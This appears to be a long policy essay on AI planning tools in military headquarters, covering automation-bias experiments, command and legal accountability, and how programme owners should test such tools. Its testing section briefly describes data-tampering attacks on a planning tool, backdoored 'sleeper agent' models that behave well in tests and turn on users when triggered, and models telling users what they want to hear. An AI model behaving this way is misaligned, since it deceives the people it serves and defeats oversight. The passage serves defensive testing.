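The usual evidence that a small staff can keep up is the claim that 20 people using the Maven Smart System did targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use it as a benchmark and look for other military processes that could save as much labour. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) write instead, in *What is Human in Judgment?*, that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, with 20 people performing about as well as the 2003 cell. A hundredfold saving in time is not the same as a hundredfold saving in staff, but 2,000 divided by 20 is 100, so one claim may have turned into the other as it was repeated.

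The figure compares headcounts from an Army corps in 2022 and a wartime targeting cell 19 years earlier. Better sensors, networks and procedures may explain part of the difference. The figure doesn't include an error rate or how many people looked at each target before anyone fired.

If both groups handled the same number of targets, each of the 20 handled a hundred times as many as each of the 2,000. Whether that matters depends on what the other 1,980 people did. If they retyped coordinates from one system into another, the headquarters loses nothing useful without them and avoids their typing errors. But if some of them knew a district well enough to notice an outdated record, it has lost a check that may not have been in anyone's job description.

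### What soldiers do with a machine's advice

The argument is weakest when applied to trust, which, unlike speed, usually leaves people able to find faults but stops them from looking. A staff with complete faith in its tool and an hour to spare could still find a fault if it looked, so its approval is a decision, though a poor one.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output despite good evidence that it is reliable. Both have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence missile system's automated tracking and identification failed. The crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings, and three people died. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian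 airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

In *Black Box Warfare*, the largest recent experimental study, 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system. The Journal of Conflict Resolution published it in July 2026. Shereshevsky (2026), who conducted the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This aversion to software disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation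 bias.

That is a serious challenge to critics who treat rubber-stamping as a fact. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, claims that high stakes and time pressure make automation bias much worse, whereas the Israeli participants became warier of the software as the stakes rose. But the result only compares trust in software with trust in officers. If people approved 60 percent of the strikes recommended by an officer and 50 percent of those recommended by a program, they would show aversion to the program, but they might not have checked either's recommendations properly.

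People may also behave differently when researchers are watching. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) raised this doubt and quoted a passage from the study. The passage mentions reports that operators in Gaza approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected militants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders made the important choice before any operator saw a target.

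Kahn and colleagues tested more directly whether people follow bad advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had seven or ten seconds to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After they answered, an AI or a human analyst usually gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people from an earlier survey who had some university education.

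In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9 percent. The totals behind these percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. For only the rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

By the researchers' count, the cadets also rejected correct AI advice 44.4 percent of the time, and the public 45.1 percent. The researchers conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias, but their count is doubtful. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four cases out of nine, 236 cadets would get AI advice about 524 times. The count for the cadets uses 516 rounds, which is nearly all of these, so it probably includes many rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer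 and had nothing to change.

The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, against 4.6 percent otherwise. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made hardly any difference. Trusting an adviser more is sensible if it has been thoroughly tested, but a brigade's staff has to rely on the programme owner's word that it has.

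Horowitz and Kahn originally designed this aircraft test for a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Its data come from 2022, so it is mainly useful as history. They estimated that the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. These figures combine responses to good and bad advice, so they don't show how often people were misled. In the later comparison with West Point, background in AI had no detectable effect.

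Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and found that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. This is encouraging, but what officers say they want from a tool may differ from how they use it in practice. The Australian Army Research Centre instead put people in realistic simulations and raised a third possibility, that some may not take the tool's data into account at all.

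None of these experiments measured how well commanders or staff officers find faults in a complete course of action. The percentages may not apply to a river-crossing plan, which has dozens of features and may have several good answers, whereas each aircraft in the West Point test had three features to check and one right answer. The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw any advice, but a commander usually sees the tool's plan first.

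### The first plan on the screen

Seeing the plan first can cause anchoring, in which the first option or number a person sees influences their later judgments. Wilcox and Metcalf blame anchoring for the half-hour delay before the Army War College team noticed that Donovan's plan ignored limits on resources. They think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Even after the team found the fault, one member defended the plan by saying "The machine said it was okay," which is closer to automation bias. Wilcox and Metcalf report no comparison with a team that got the same flawed plan from a colleague, so it is unclear how much it mattered that the plan came from a machine.

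At the river, anchoring might look like good staff work. The screen shows Site A, so the officers spend an hour improving the guard force, the order of march and the route there. Each improvement is real, but nobody asks about Site B. The same could happen with a plan a colonel sketched on a whiteboard.

Trust can remove the ability to find faults only through loss of skill, which happens more slowly. An officer who has worked out many march tables by hand will probably notice that 12 minutes is too short for a column that needs 18, but one who has only ever read the software's figure may not.

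An experiment at the US Army's staff college shows how much planning practice officers could lose. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that 14 students took about five hours to do a mission analysis by hand, or roughly 70 hours of work in total. Two students with AI agents took two hours, including one to set up the agents, for a total of four. The AI team's briefing scored 60 percent for equivalence to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams. It lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, because of gaps in the students' instructions to the agents.

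The 14 students had also spent five hours studying the ground, the enemy and the order, and a staff needs that knowledge to find faults later. The article accepts that automation bias and loss of skill are legitimate concerns, as is the danger that a fluent text will hide disagreements a human staff would have argued about. It argues that good use of AI frees officers from routine work and sharpens their judgment. That is more plausible for majors who learned to plan without AI than for lieutenants who never do the routine work, but none of these studies followed officers long enough to measure a change in either direction.

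### People anchor commanders too

Human staffs also produce bad plans, as the 48 percent score that Nellis Air Force Base reported for people in DASH-3 shows. An operations officer who has favoured Site A since noon can anchor a commander as firmly as software can. Exhausted commanders were signing long orders they had barely read well before planning software existed, so if approvals can be empty, the problem is not new.

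This reply is correct, but it extends the argument to human staffs instead of refuting it. It also leaves out the difference in speed. Staff officers who need hours to write a plan give others time to read it, and they can't replace it with a new one every ten minutes.

A better reply is that a planning tool can free time for checking. Writing for the Modern War Institute, three officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division describe one way of doing this. At a training centre in Louisiana, their staff talked a plan through, and 30 minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. The staff had done their thinking before the tool wrote anything, so it had less chance to anchor them.

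However, a headquarters may not spend the time it saves on checking. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says AI could let people concentrate on higher-level choices, but only "in a perfect world". Shereshevsky, drawing on theoretical work with Yuval Shany, expects armed forces to use the extra capacity to attack more. In his example, people find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. At that rate it would find more than 18,000 in a year, and reviewing each with the same care would take over 180 times as many hours.

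The same could happen in planning. If a brigade saves three hours on mission analysis, its commander can use them to question the plan, or the division above can set the deadline three hours earlier. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that people have less opportunity to deliberate when they come to associate success with speed. Whoever sets the deadline therefore largely determines whether a tool frees time for checking.

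### Checks that a headquarters can try

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 research review, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people question the output and verify it independently. This suggests that having officers do part of the work themselves will help more than a warning label on the screen.

The staff could write short estimates before anyone opens the tool. The engineer would note a preferred site and a bridging time, and the intelligence officer would note where the enemy's guns probably are. If the tool then proposes Site A and the engineer has written Site B, the staff has a disagreement to settle. Wilcox and Metcalf also want people to think about a problem before they consult AI, but their own game shows that a delay alone is not enough. They discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start, but the players turned to it as soon as they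 could and still became anchored. Writing an answer down first may work better, although people may then defend it too stubbornly.

Showing rejected options, such as the best plan for each site, should also weaken anchoring, because the staff can compare them with the first plan. The evidence for this is only indirect.

The tool can also show its assumptions and the dates of its data. The Israeli experiments support this to some extent, since more detail removed participants' reluctance to rely on the software, and the researchers say that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. But making people more willing to approve a recommendation helps only when the recommendation is right. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published *Beyond Targeting*, warns that language models can invent justifications and make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Showing a date is safer than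 showing a paragraph of reasons. For example, "Bank at Site A last surveyed 14 months ago" takes three seconds to read and gives the commander a reason to send a patrol.

A second reviewer helps if the two work independently. If each finds 60 percent of serious faults, together they would find 84 percent, because both would miss a fault only 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the second reviewer relaxes after seeing the first one's signature and finds only 30 percent, the total falls to 72 percent. If both consult the same wrong record, the second reviewer adds nothing. The second officer should therefore review the plan without seeing the first one's verdict and check at least one important fact against another source.

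Trainers could replace these invented percentages with measurements by planting known faults in some of the tool's plans and counting how many the staff finds. They would also need to include sound plans, or a staff that rejected everything would get a perfect score. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a staff finds 12 of 20 planted faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. Wilcox and Metcalf similarly recommend that planners break the models in training to see the weaknesses for themselves.

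Planted errors also give users a reason to keep looking for faults, at least in exercises. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. As a planning tool improves, its users may therefore become worse at catching the faults that remain.

CSET recommends training operators thoroughly, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations, and regularly certifying the units that use these systems. It also recommends that each unit have an officer who records system faults and user mistakes. The West Point results are consistent with the idea that training helps, but cadets differ from the public in more than their training, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the cause. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a very short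 course could backfire by giving officers just enough knowledge to trust the tool more.

A qualification for reviewing plans should therefore test whether officers can find faults within the time they will have on the job. Suppose an officer finds most of the errors planted in a test plan when given an hour. If the headquarters then allows ten minutes to review a real plan, the qualification is little evidence that the officer could have found anything wrong with it.

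## What commanders and staff officers already answer for

Armed forces had rules about who answers for a bad plan long before planning software existed. Some are in doctrine, the official teaching on how to command and fight, and others are in the law of war and military criminal law. The rules differ in how much a person must have known to be held responsible, which matters when a tool produced part of the plan.

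### What doctrine expects of a commander

*Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command, lets commanders delegate authority to subordinates, including their staff. Subordinates answer to the commander for how they use that authority, but the commander remains "solely responsible and accountable" for what they do with it. An older Army manual, since replaced, said more bluntly that commanders "cannot delegate responsibility". For example, a brigade commander can let the operations officer choose the order of march, but must still answer for it if the wrong battalion goes first.

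These rules cover delegation to people, and a planning tool isn't a subordinate. It can't be demoted or give evidence to an inquiry. If a commander lets the tool pick the crossing site, the commander answers for that choice as if they had made it alone.

Australia states the rule more strongly. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) makes commanders accountable for what happens on their watch "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault". A brigade commander would answer for a wrong entry in a mapping database that he or she had never seen. *Command* also separates accountability from punishment. It attributes most errors to misunderstood expectations, or to a gap between what people can do and what others expect of them, and punishment fixes neither. It also warns that excessive enforcement makes people afraid to fail.

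The Australian doctrine seems to contradict itself here, because it also makes the power and ability to do what is expected a precondition of responsibility. A commander has no direct power over an error in a distant database. The two passages are consistent only if "power" means power over the command as a whole. The commander could have asked how old the survey of Site A was, or sent someone to look.

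The doctrine's example of good practice is General Joseph Votel's response to a 2017 US raid in Yemen that led to the death of a serviceman, the loss of an aircraft and civilian casualties. Votel, then head of US Central Command, said in public testimony that he accepted responsibility. He kept his post for another two years. The public had someone who answered for the raid, which is half of accountability, but it is harder to see what consequences he faced.

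U.S. Army doctrine also distinguishes taking a risk from gambling, in which a commander risks the force "without a reasonable level of information about the outcome". A simulated success rate counts as such information only if someone in the headquarters knows the simulator's assumptions about the enemy.

A commander who skips a check after weighing the danger of a faulty plan against the danger of delay, even roughly, is taking a risk rather than gambling. Suppose one plan in ten has a serious fault, and a check would find 60 percent of those faults. Checking then reduces the risk of a serious fault from 10 percent to 4 percent. If the check takes an hour, and the enemy's movement in that hour adds 8 percentage points to the chance of failure, the brigade does better to go at once, but if the delay adds only 2 points, it does better to check. A commander who skips the check without considering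 either danger is gambling, even if the plan works.

### What staff officers answer for

Staff officers answer more narrowly, for the quality of their own estimates. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2* (2024), a paper on large-scale combat operations, Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues quote a warning from the Army's 2022 manual for staffs that neglected running estimates can lead to "flawed plans or bad decisions". They complain that staffs often give commanders raw figures, such as a count of vehicles, without explaining what follows from them. If the facts are 2, 4 and 3, they write, the commander needs the sum, 9. Officers must also be able to show their work when asked, so that others can verify it.

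A planning tool makes it easy to produce a score and hard to explain it. Suppose the engineer reports that the bank at Site A will bear heavy trucks but, when the commander asks why, can say only that the tool rated it 0.9. Judged by the reasons given for it, the estimate is poor even if the bank turns out to be firm. The engineer could support it well enough, without understanding the software, by citing a survey of the bank, the survey's date and the weight of a loaded bridging truck.

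Ringquist and Thompson, who both teach at the Army's staff college, expect staff officers to give the commander unbiased information (*Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, 2026). They share the concern about loss of skill but think it unwise to ignore a tool that could improve a decision.

A bad estimate may not be solely the staff's fault. Villanueva and colleagues write that one likely cause is commanders who can't or won't say what information they need. A commander who never mentions that the brigade must hold the bridge after 06:00 can hardly blame the staff for not planning a guard for it.

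### Planners and the law of attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions, protects civilians in wars between states. Article 57 covers precautions in attack and places several of its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so planners have legal duties alongside commanders. Switzerland at first accepted these duties only for officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but dropped that condition in 2005.

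A presentation from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) breaks the article into seven duties. An armed force must:

- take constant care to spare civilians in all its military operations
- do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful
- choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, as far as is feasible
- refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage
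- cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be protected
- warn civilians in advance, if circumstances permit
- choose the target that endangers civilians least, when several would bring a similar advantage

The treaty defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the adversary. Building a bridge isn't an attack, so most of these duties have no bearing on the choice between Site A and Site B. The duty of constant care is broader and would matter if one route ran through a crowded village. If the plan for Site A also includes shelling a farmhouse on the far bank because a database lists it as an enemy lookout post, the shelling is an attack. The officer who put the farmhouse into the plan and the commander who approves the plan both have a duty to ensure that someone verifies the target. The database entry doesn't verify it unless somebody knows where the entry came from.

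In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl says the phrase about those who plan or decide on an attack is one of the few places where the law of war clearly implies a human being. She doubts that real people fit the law's model of a person who reasons without bias and stays in control of technology. In one of her examples, software is trained to spot threats from the way people move. It flags a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from its training data. Although the flag isn't a legal classification, an officer who already expects trouble may accept it without checking.

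### How much checking is feasible

Protocol I does not define "feasible". When ratifying it, the United Kingdom said it understood the word to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Several other states made similar statements. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that states still disagree about which precautions are feasible, and that the answer can depend on how important and urgent it is to destroy the target. If a drone is free and could look at the farmhouse in ten minutes, looking is feasible. Sending a patrol across the river before the attack probably isn't.

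Better technology can raise the standard officers are held to. The Lieber Institute's *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot* argues that the meaning of "feasible" has kept pace with new ways of gathering and combining information. An officer who didn't check the latest picture of the farmhouse can hardly claim that checking was impracticable if a tool could display it in three seconds.

The law is less clear when a headquarters creates its own time pressure, for example by letting the tool revise its plan every ten minutes. "All the circumstances at the time" could include that pressure. A sensible reading would exclude it, because otherwise an army could reduce its legal duties by buying faster software.

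The law judges people on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. The best-known case is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948, although it convicted him of others. It found that he could honestly have believed the destruction was necessary, given the facts as they appeared to him. An honest mistake about the farmhouse could be excusable for the same reason. But "reasonably available" information includes more than what was on the screen, such as a photograph that could have been opened with one click.

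The United States signed Protocol I in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel and India are not parties either. All three are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, and the United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Its Law of War Manual used to deny any legal presumption that a person or object is civilian. The 2023 revision, which Lawfare quotes alongside the old wording, requires officers to identify military objectives "in good faith based on the information available at the time". The U.S. Department of Defense says the revised manual describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information shows otherwise. In the farmhouse case, American and British officers would therefore have much the same duty, although only the British have it by treaty.

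### When a mistake becomes a crime

The state is the first to answer for a breach of Article 57, and may have to pay compensation. Convicting a person of a war crime also requires proof of a mental element, meaning what the accused knew or intended. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers intentional attacks on civilians, and attacks launched in the knowledge that they will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Under Protocol I, an act counts among the most serious breaches only if it is "wilful". In the 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilful" includes recklessness but excludes mere negligence.

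An officer who carelessly trusted the farmhouse label would therefore be negligent but probably not a war criminal. If testers had warned the officer that a third of such labels were wrong, having the battery fire anyway would look much more like recklessness, although not every court would accept recklessness as enough for a war crime conviction.

People can also commit war crimes by failing to act. The ICRC gives the example of depriving a prisoner of war of a fair trial, which officials usually do through inaction. Command responsibility likewise makes commanders criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent, stop or report, but the knowledge required for liability varies. The Australian Defence Force explains that under Australian law, the commander must have known of the crime or been reckless about it. The International Criminal Court can also convict a military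 commander who merely should have known.

Command responsibility does not cover a tool's mistakes, because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and software can't commit one. It would apply if an artillery officer kept shelling farmhouses he knew were full of families, citing the tool's labels as justification, and his commander knew and let him continue.

### Plans that fail without breaking the law of war

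If the bridge opens at 08:00 and enemy shells kill 30 soldiers waiting to cross, nobody on the brigade's side has broken the law of war, because Article 57 protects civilians rather than an army's own troops. The commander and staff would answer for those deaths only under doctrine and military criminal law.

In the United States, the main offence is dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Prosecutors must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. Neglect means taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would in the same situation. Someone who tries hard but fails through lack of ability is not derelict. The Manual for Courts-Martial gives the example of a recruit who makes an earnest effort on the rifle range but fails to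 qualify. Australian commanders can use the Defence Force Discipline Act 1982 against professional negligence.

The collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain shows how the American rule can work when confusing equipment contributes to a failure. The ship hit a tanker near Singapore in August 2017, and ten sailors died. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, still pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, and he received a reprimand and lost $6,000 in pay. A badly designed tool doesn't excuse the person in command, though the case doesn't establish that he deserved most of the blame.

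An army can also remove a commander without a trial, simply because a superior has lost confidence in him or her. The table shows which rules would apply to the late bridge.

| Rule | What it takes to apply | The late bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's accountability in doctrine | Holding the command | Applies |
| Removal from command | A superior's loss of confidence | Can apply |
| Staff officer's duty to keep sound estimates | Responsibility for the estimate | Applies |
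| Dereliction of duty (US) | Neglect or wilful failure to perform a duty | Applies if someone neglected a duty |
| Article 57 precautions | An attack or other operation that puts civilians at risk | Does not cover the soldiers' deaths |
| War crimes | Intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness | Do not apply |
| Command responsibility for crimes | A subordinate's crime that the commander knew or should have known about | Does not apply |

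The rules that require the least proof of what an officer knew generally carry the mildest penalties. A commander can lose a post, but should not go to prison, over an error he or she knew nothing about.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers argue that machines can leave nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which deals with machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Applied to a planning tool, the argument runs as follows:

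1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they knew, or could have known, that their action risked causing it, and had enough control to avoid it.
2. The users of an opaque tool may lack that knowledge or that control.
3. Everyone else involved may lack it too, and the tool itself cannot bear blame.
4. A harm may therefore occur for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

The premise that blame requires knowledge and control is hard to deny. Aristotle excused people who acted under force or in ignorance. But the words "could have known" are important, because if only actual knowledge counted, an officer could escape blame by deliberately not looking at the survey.

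The claim about users is weaker than it seems, because a tool can be opaque without hiding the facts that matter. Officers cannot trace how a language model came to prefer Site A, but they can find out when someone last surveyed the bank, and everyone in a headquarters knows that records go out of date. The claim is much stronger for outputs that nobody can check against other information, such as a prediction that the enemy will take 40 minutes to react. The commander has less control as 02:00 approaches.

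The users' ignorance creates a gap in accountability only if the people who built, tested and supplied the tool were also blameless, a premise that short versions of the argument often leave out. Those people's duties may close much of the gap.

One reply is that choosing to rely on an unverified tool is itself blameworthy. Ringquist and Thompson quote Aristotle's remark that "it is absurd to make external circumstances responsible and not oneself". Aristotle also approved of doubling the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober. Similarly, a commander who didn't know that the plan was faulty may have known that nobody had checked it. Ringquist and Thompson also insist that responsibility "cannot be delegated to a machine", but this alone doesn't answer the argument, because one of its premises is that machines can't bear blame.

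This reply works when officers freely chose to rely on the tool and did so carelessly. It is less convincing when the army issued the tool and ordered the brigade to use it. It fails if testers had examined the tool thoroughly and found it reliable, because trusting it was then reasonable, even though it was wrong that night.

Another reply is that duties can attach to a role regardless of what the person in it knew. Australia takes this position on commanders. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* supports it by observing that a court can convict and punish a fallible commander but not a fallible robot. The article therefore argues that decisions should remain attributable to a commander. It concedes that this demand may come from emotion, since people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors, but defends it as a protection against arbitrary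 power.

Role duties guarantee that somebody is accountable for a failure and has to explain it and put it right, even if nobody deserves blame. Holding commanders accountable in this way seems fair because they accept the post knowing its terms, but it would be unfair to imprison one for an error that no reasonable person could have found.

### Three engineers and one collapsed bank

Three hypothetical versions of the same night each have a different engineer on the brigade's staff. In all three, the tool recommends Site A and lists its bank as firm, although the bank collapsed last winter. The trucks get stuck, the bridge opens at 08:00 and shellfire kills 30 waiting soldiers.

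Captain Moreno gets the plan at 22:00 and spends 15 minutes on it. She sees that the survey is 14 months old and calls up a recent satellite picture. A shadow hides the collapse, so she reports the bank as firm. She is wrong, but she has done what a careful engineer would do, so she is not derelict and deserves little or no blame for the deaths. She still has to explain her estimate to the inquiry, and her account may lead the brigade to stop relying on a single picture. If most engineers would have noticed the collapse, she may need more training or a different job, but an honest lack of skill is still not dereliction.

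Captain Lind has the same hour and the same picture available. He opens neither the survey nor the picture, but tells the commander that he has checked the bank. This is plainly neglect, and if he meant to deceive the commander, he has also made a false official statement, which is a separate offence. The software's opacity doesn't excuse him, because he could have checked the bank without understanding the software.

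His best defence is that he would have misread the shadow too. If so, his neglect may have made no difference to the 30 deaths. That matters in law because an American court-martial can impose a heavier sentence for dereliction that results in death. But the defence doesn't excuse the neglect, because he skipped the check without knowing what the picture would show.

Captain Osei first sees the three new plans at 01:40, after the rising river has forced the tool to start again. Each plan takes 15 minutes to check, and the bridging deadline is 20 minutes away, so nobody can fairly blame her for not checking them all. She does have time to say, "I haven't checked these, and the survey of Site A is 14 months old." Saying so takes five seconds and fulfils her duty, which she neglects if she keeps quiet and lets the commander assume that she has checked.

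Her warning gives the commander the knowledge that may be missing according to the responsibility-gap argument. Going ahead may still be right if the enemy is close and waiting would probably lead to more deaths. If a higher headquarters shortened the deadline because the tool was fast, that headquarters has to explain why it left no time for checking. If the river rose late and everyone acted sensibly, the deaths may be nobody's fault. The argument is right about that case, but a staff working from paper maps and a late forecast could have suffered the same loss.

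The answer changes if it was the farmhouse that Osei had no time to check. A commander may accept an unchecked risk to the brigade's own soldiers, because sending them into danger is part of command, but should presume that a building is civilian when there is doubt. If the only evidence that the farmhouse is a military target is a label that nobody can trace, the commander should not shell it, even if that delays opening the bridge.

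## What programme owners should answer for

All three engineers used a tool that other people had set up long before that night. Those people had picked the database that listed Site A's bank as firm and decided whether the screen would show how old the record was. A brigade can't revisit such choices at 22:00. The programme owner should answer for them, even if a vendor did the work.

### Seven choices made before anyone opens the tool

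| Choice | The programme owner's duty | Evidence of having met it | Sign of having failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Know who keeps each dataset and how old it may get | A list with an owner, a date and an age limit for every dataset | Nobody can say who last surveyed Site A |
| Built-in rules | Have a reason for every rule that deletes plans | A list of the rules, each with its reason and the officer who approved it | The staff discovers the artillery rule by asking why Site B is missing |
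| Default weights | Justify the defaults and show them to the commander | A record of who chose them, and test results with other weights | Every brigade still uses the settings from the vendor's demonstration |
| Number of options shown | Match it to what a staff can check | Trials that timed officers checking two, three and five plans | The tool shows three because three fit on the screen |
| Model version | Keep it fixed until a new version passes its tests | A version number on every plan, and a test report for that version | Plans change overnight and no headquarters had any notice |
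| Logging | Keep enough to reconstruct any plan | A trial in which testers rebuild last month's plan from the log | The log holds the three plans on the screen but not the other 197 |
| Limits of use | Say what the tool has been through in testing and what it hasn't | One page naming the missions, terrain and weather in the tests | The manual says only that the tool "supports all operations" |

Logging is the easiest of these to get wrong. Suppose the log for the river crossing records which database the tool queried but not the data it retrieved. If the mapping agency corrects the entry for Site A the next morning, investigators who check that database will find the collapsed bank listed and may conclude that the commander ignored it. The log therefore needs a copy of the retrieved data, along with the weights, the active rules, all 200 drafts and the name of anyone who changed a setting.

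Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the tool's record of its reasoning to be faithful as well as readable. They also want vendors to declare where they cannot explain the output. Faithfulness is harder to achieve because language models can generate justifications that do not reflect how they produced an output.

Stated limits matter because AI systems tend to fail in settings unlike their training data. CSET recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context their units may use such a tool, but a commander can do this only if the programme owner has said which conditions the tests covered. A useful statement might read "tested on rivers up to 100 metres wide, with bank surveys less than six months old". Site A's 14-month-old survey falls outside that limit, so the tool could mark every plan that uses the site.

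### Data that units keep to themselves

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see access to unit-held data as the main obstacle, and they give an example of how one missing detail can spoil a plan. A target requires four missiles of a particular type, and the tool finds a squadron with two pilots and two available F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles. The plan looks complete, but only some pilots are qualified to fire that missile, and the squadron keeps the list, so somebody has to ask for it. A plan that relies on the brigade's bridging company could have the same problem if the tool counts the company's trucks but not its trained crews.

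Data owners hold back because they worry that outsiders will misunderstand their data, overlook its limitations or find errors in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call these concerns reasonable, but want the owners to help design how the tool uses their data instead of restricting access. A Pentagon review ordered common data standards 20 years ago. Since then the services have become much better at sharing the positions of their units, but not the locations of ammunition, trucks and drivers. In January 2026 Secretary Hegseth ordered the services to publish and maintain catalogues of their data.

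A catalogue makes data easier to find but no more accurate. Suppose each record has a 1 percent chance of going out of date every month, and a plan relies on 20 records. If all are a month old, the chance that every one is still right is 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. If all are 14 months old, it is 0.99²⁸⁰, or about 6 percent. Most of the errors would be harmless, but the tool cannot distinguish those from the harmful ones.

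The mapping agency answers for the entry on Site A's bank. The programme owner answers for connecting the tool to a dataset nobody maintains, and for hiding the age of the records. An army that punishes data owners for every error a new user finds will get less data, so it should reserve punishment for owners who knew about an error and did not report it.

### Testing a tool that writes plans

Test scenarios should resemble the missions that brigades expect, with logistics reports as late and messy as real ones. The vendor should not see the scenarios in advance, because its engineers could tune the tool to pass.

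The number of scenarios limits what a test can show. If a tool produces sound plans in all of n independent tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Twenty sound plans for river crossings therefore rule out only failure rates above about 15 percent. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 percent takes 300 tests without a failure. A simulator could run those overnight, but an officer who spent 15 minutes judging each plan would need 75 hours.

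To test how the tool handles stale or missing data, testers can take a scenario it handles well and damage one record at a time. They might delete the slope of the bank at Site A, or backdate its survey by 14 months. A sound tool flags the problem on every plan that uses the site. If nothing on the screen changes, the tool is ignoring the record or filling the gap with a guess. Some of these tests can be marked without an expert. For example, if the river rises by a metre and everything else stays the same, the bridge should not take less time to build.

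Testing for deception needs a team that plays the enemy and can tamper only with what an enemy could reach. The team might set out dummy guns, send false position signals or alter a database entry to make the tool rank a chosen site first. A good measure is the number of changes the team needs to succeed. If one false entry is enough, the tool should require a second source before it relies on that kind of entry.

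Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that have been tampered with to behave normally in tests but work against their users when a particular trigger appears. Experiments suggest that this behaviour can persist through standard safety measures, including tests in which people try to provoke it. A good test score therefore can't replace knowing where a model came from and who could have altered it.

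They also warn that a model may tell its users what they want to hear. Testers can check for this by running the same crossing twice, the second time with a note that the commander likes Site A. The note may reasonably change the ranking, but it should not change the predicted casualties.

A comparison with human staffs should include staffs that use the tool, because no brigade would use it without a staff. Testers could give the tool to one group of staffs but not another, give both the same information and deadline, and have the judges mark the plans without knowing which group wrote them. It would also help to score the tool's unedited plans. Suppose staffs without the tool produce viable plans 70 percent of the time, the tool alone 80 percent, and staffs with the tool 75 percent. The tool helps, but its users are also spoiling or rejecting some of its good plans, which is a problem to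 address through training or screen design.

### An update that improves the average

The vendor of the brigade's tool replaces the language model inside it. Testers run the old and new versions on the same 200 invented scenarios and count how many produce a plan that a panel of officers judges viable:

| Scenarios | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| River crossings (20) | 18 (90%) | 12 (60%) |
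| Other missions (180) | 144 (80%) | 162 (90%) |
| All missions (200) | 162 (81%) | 174 (87%) |

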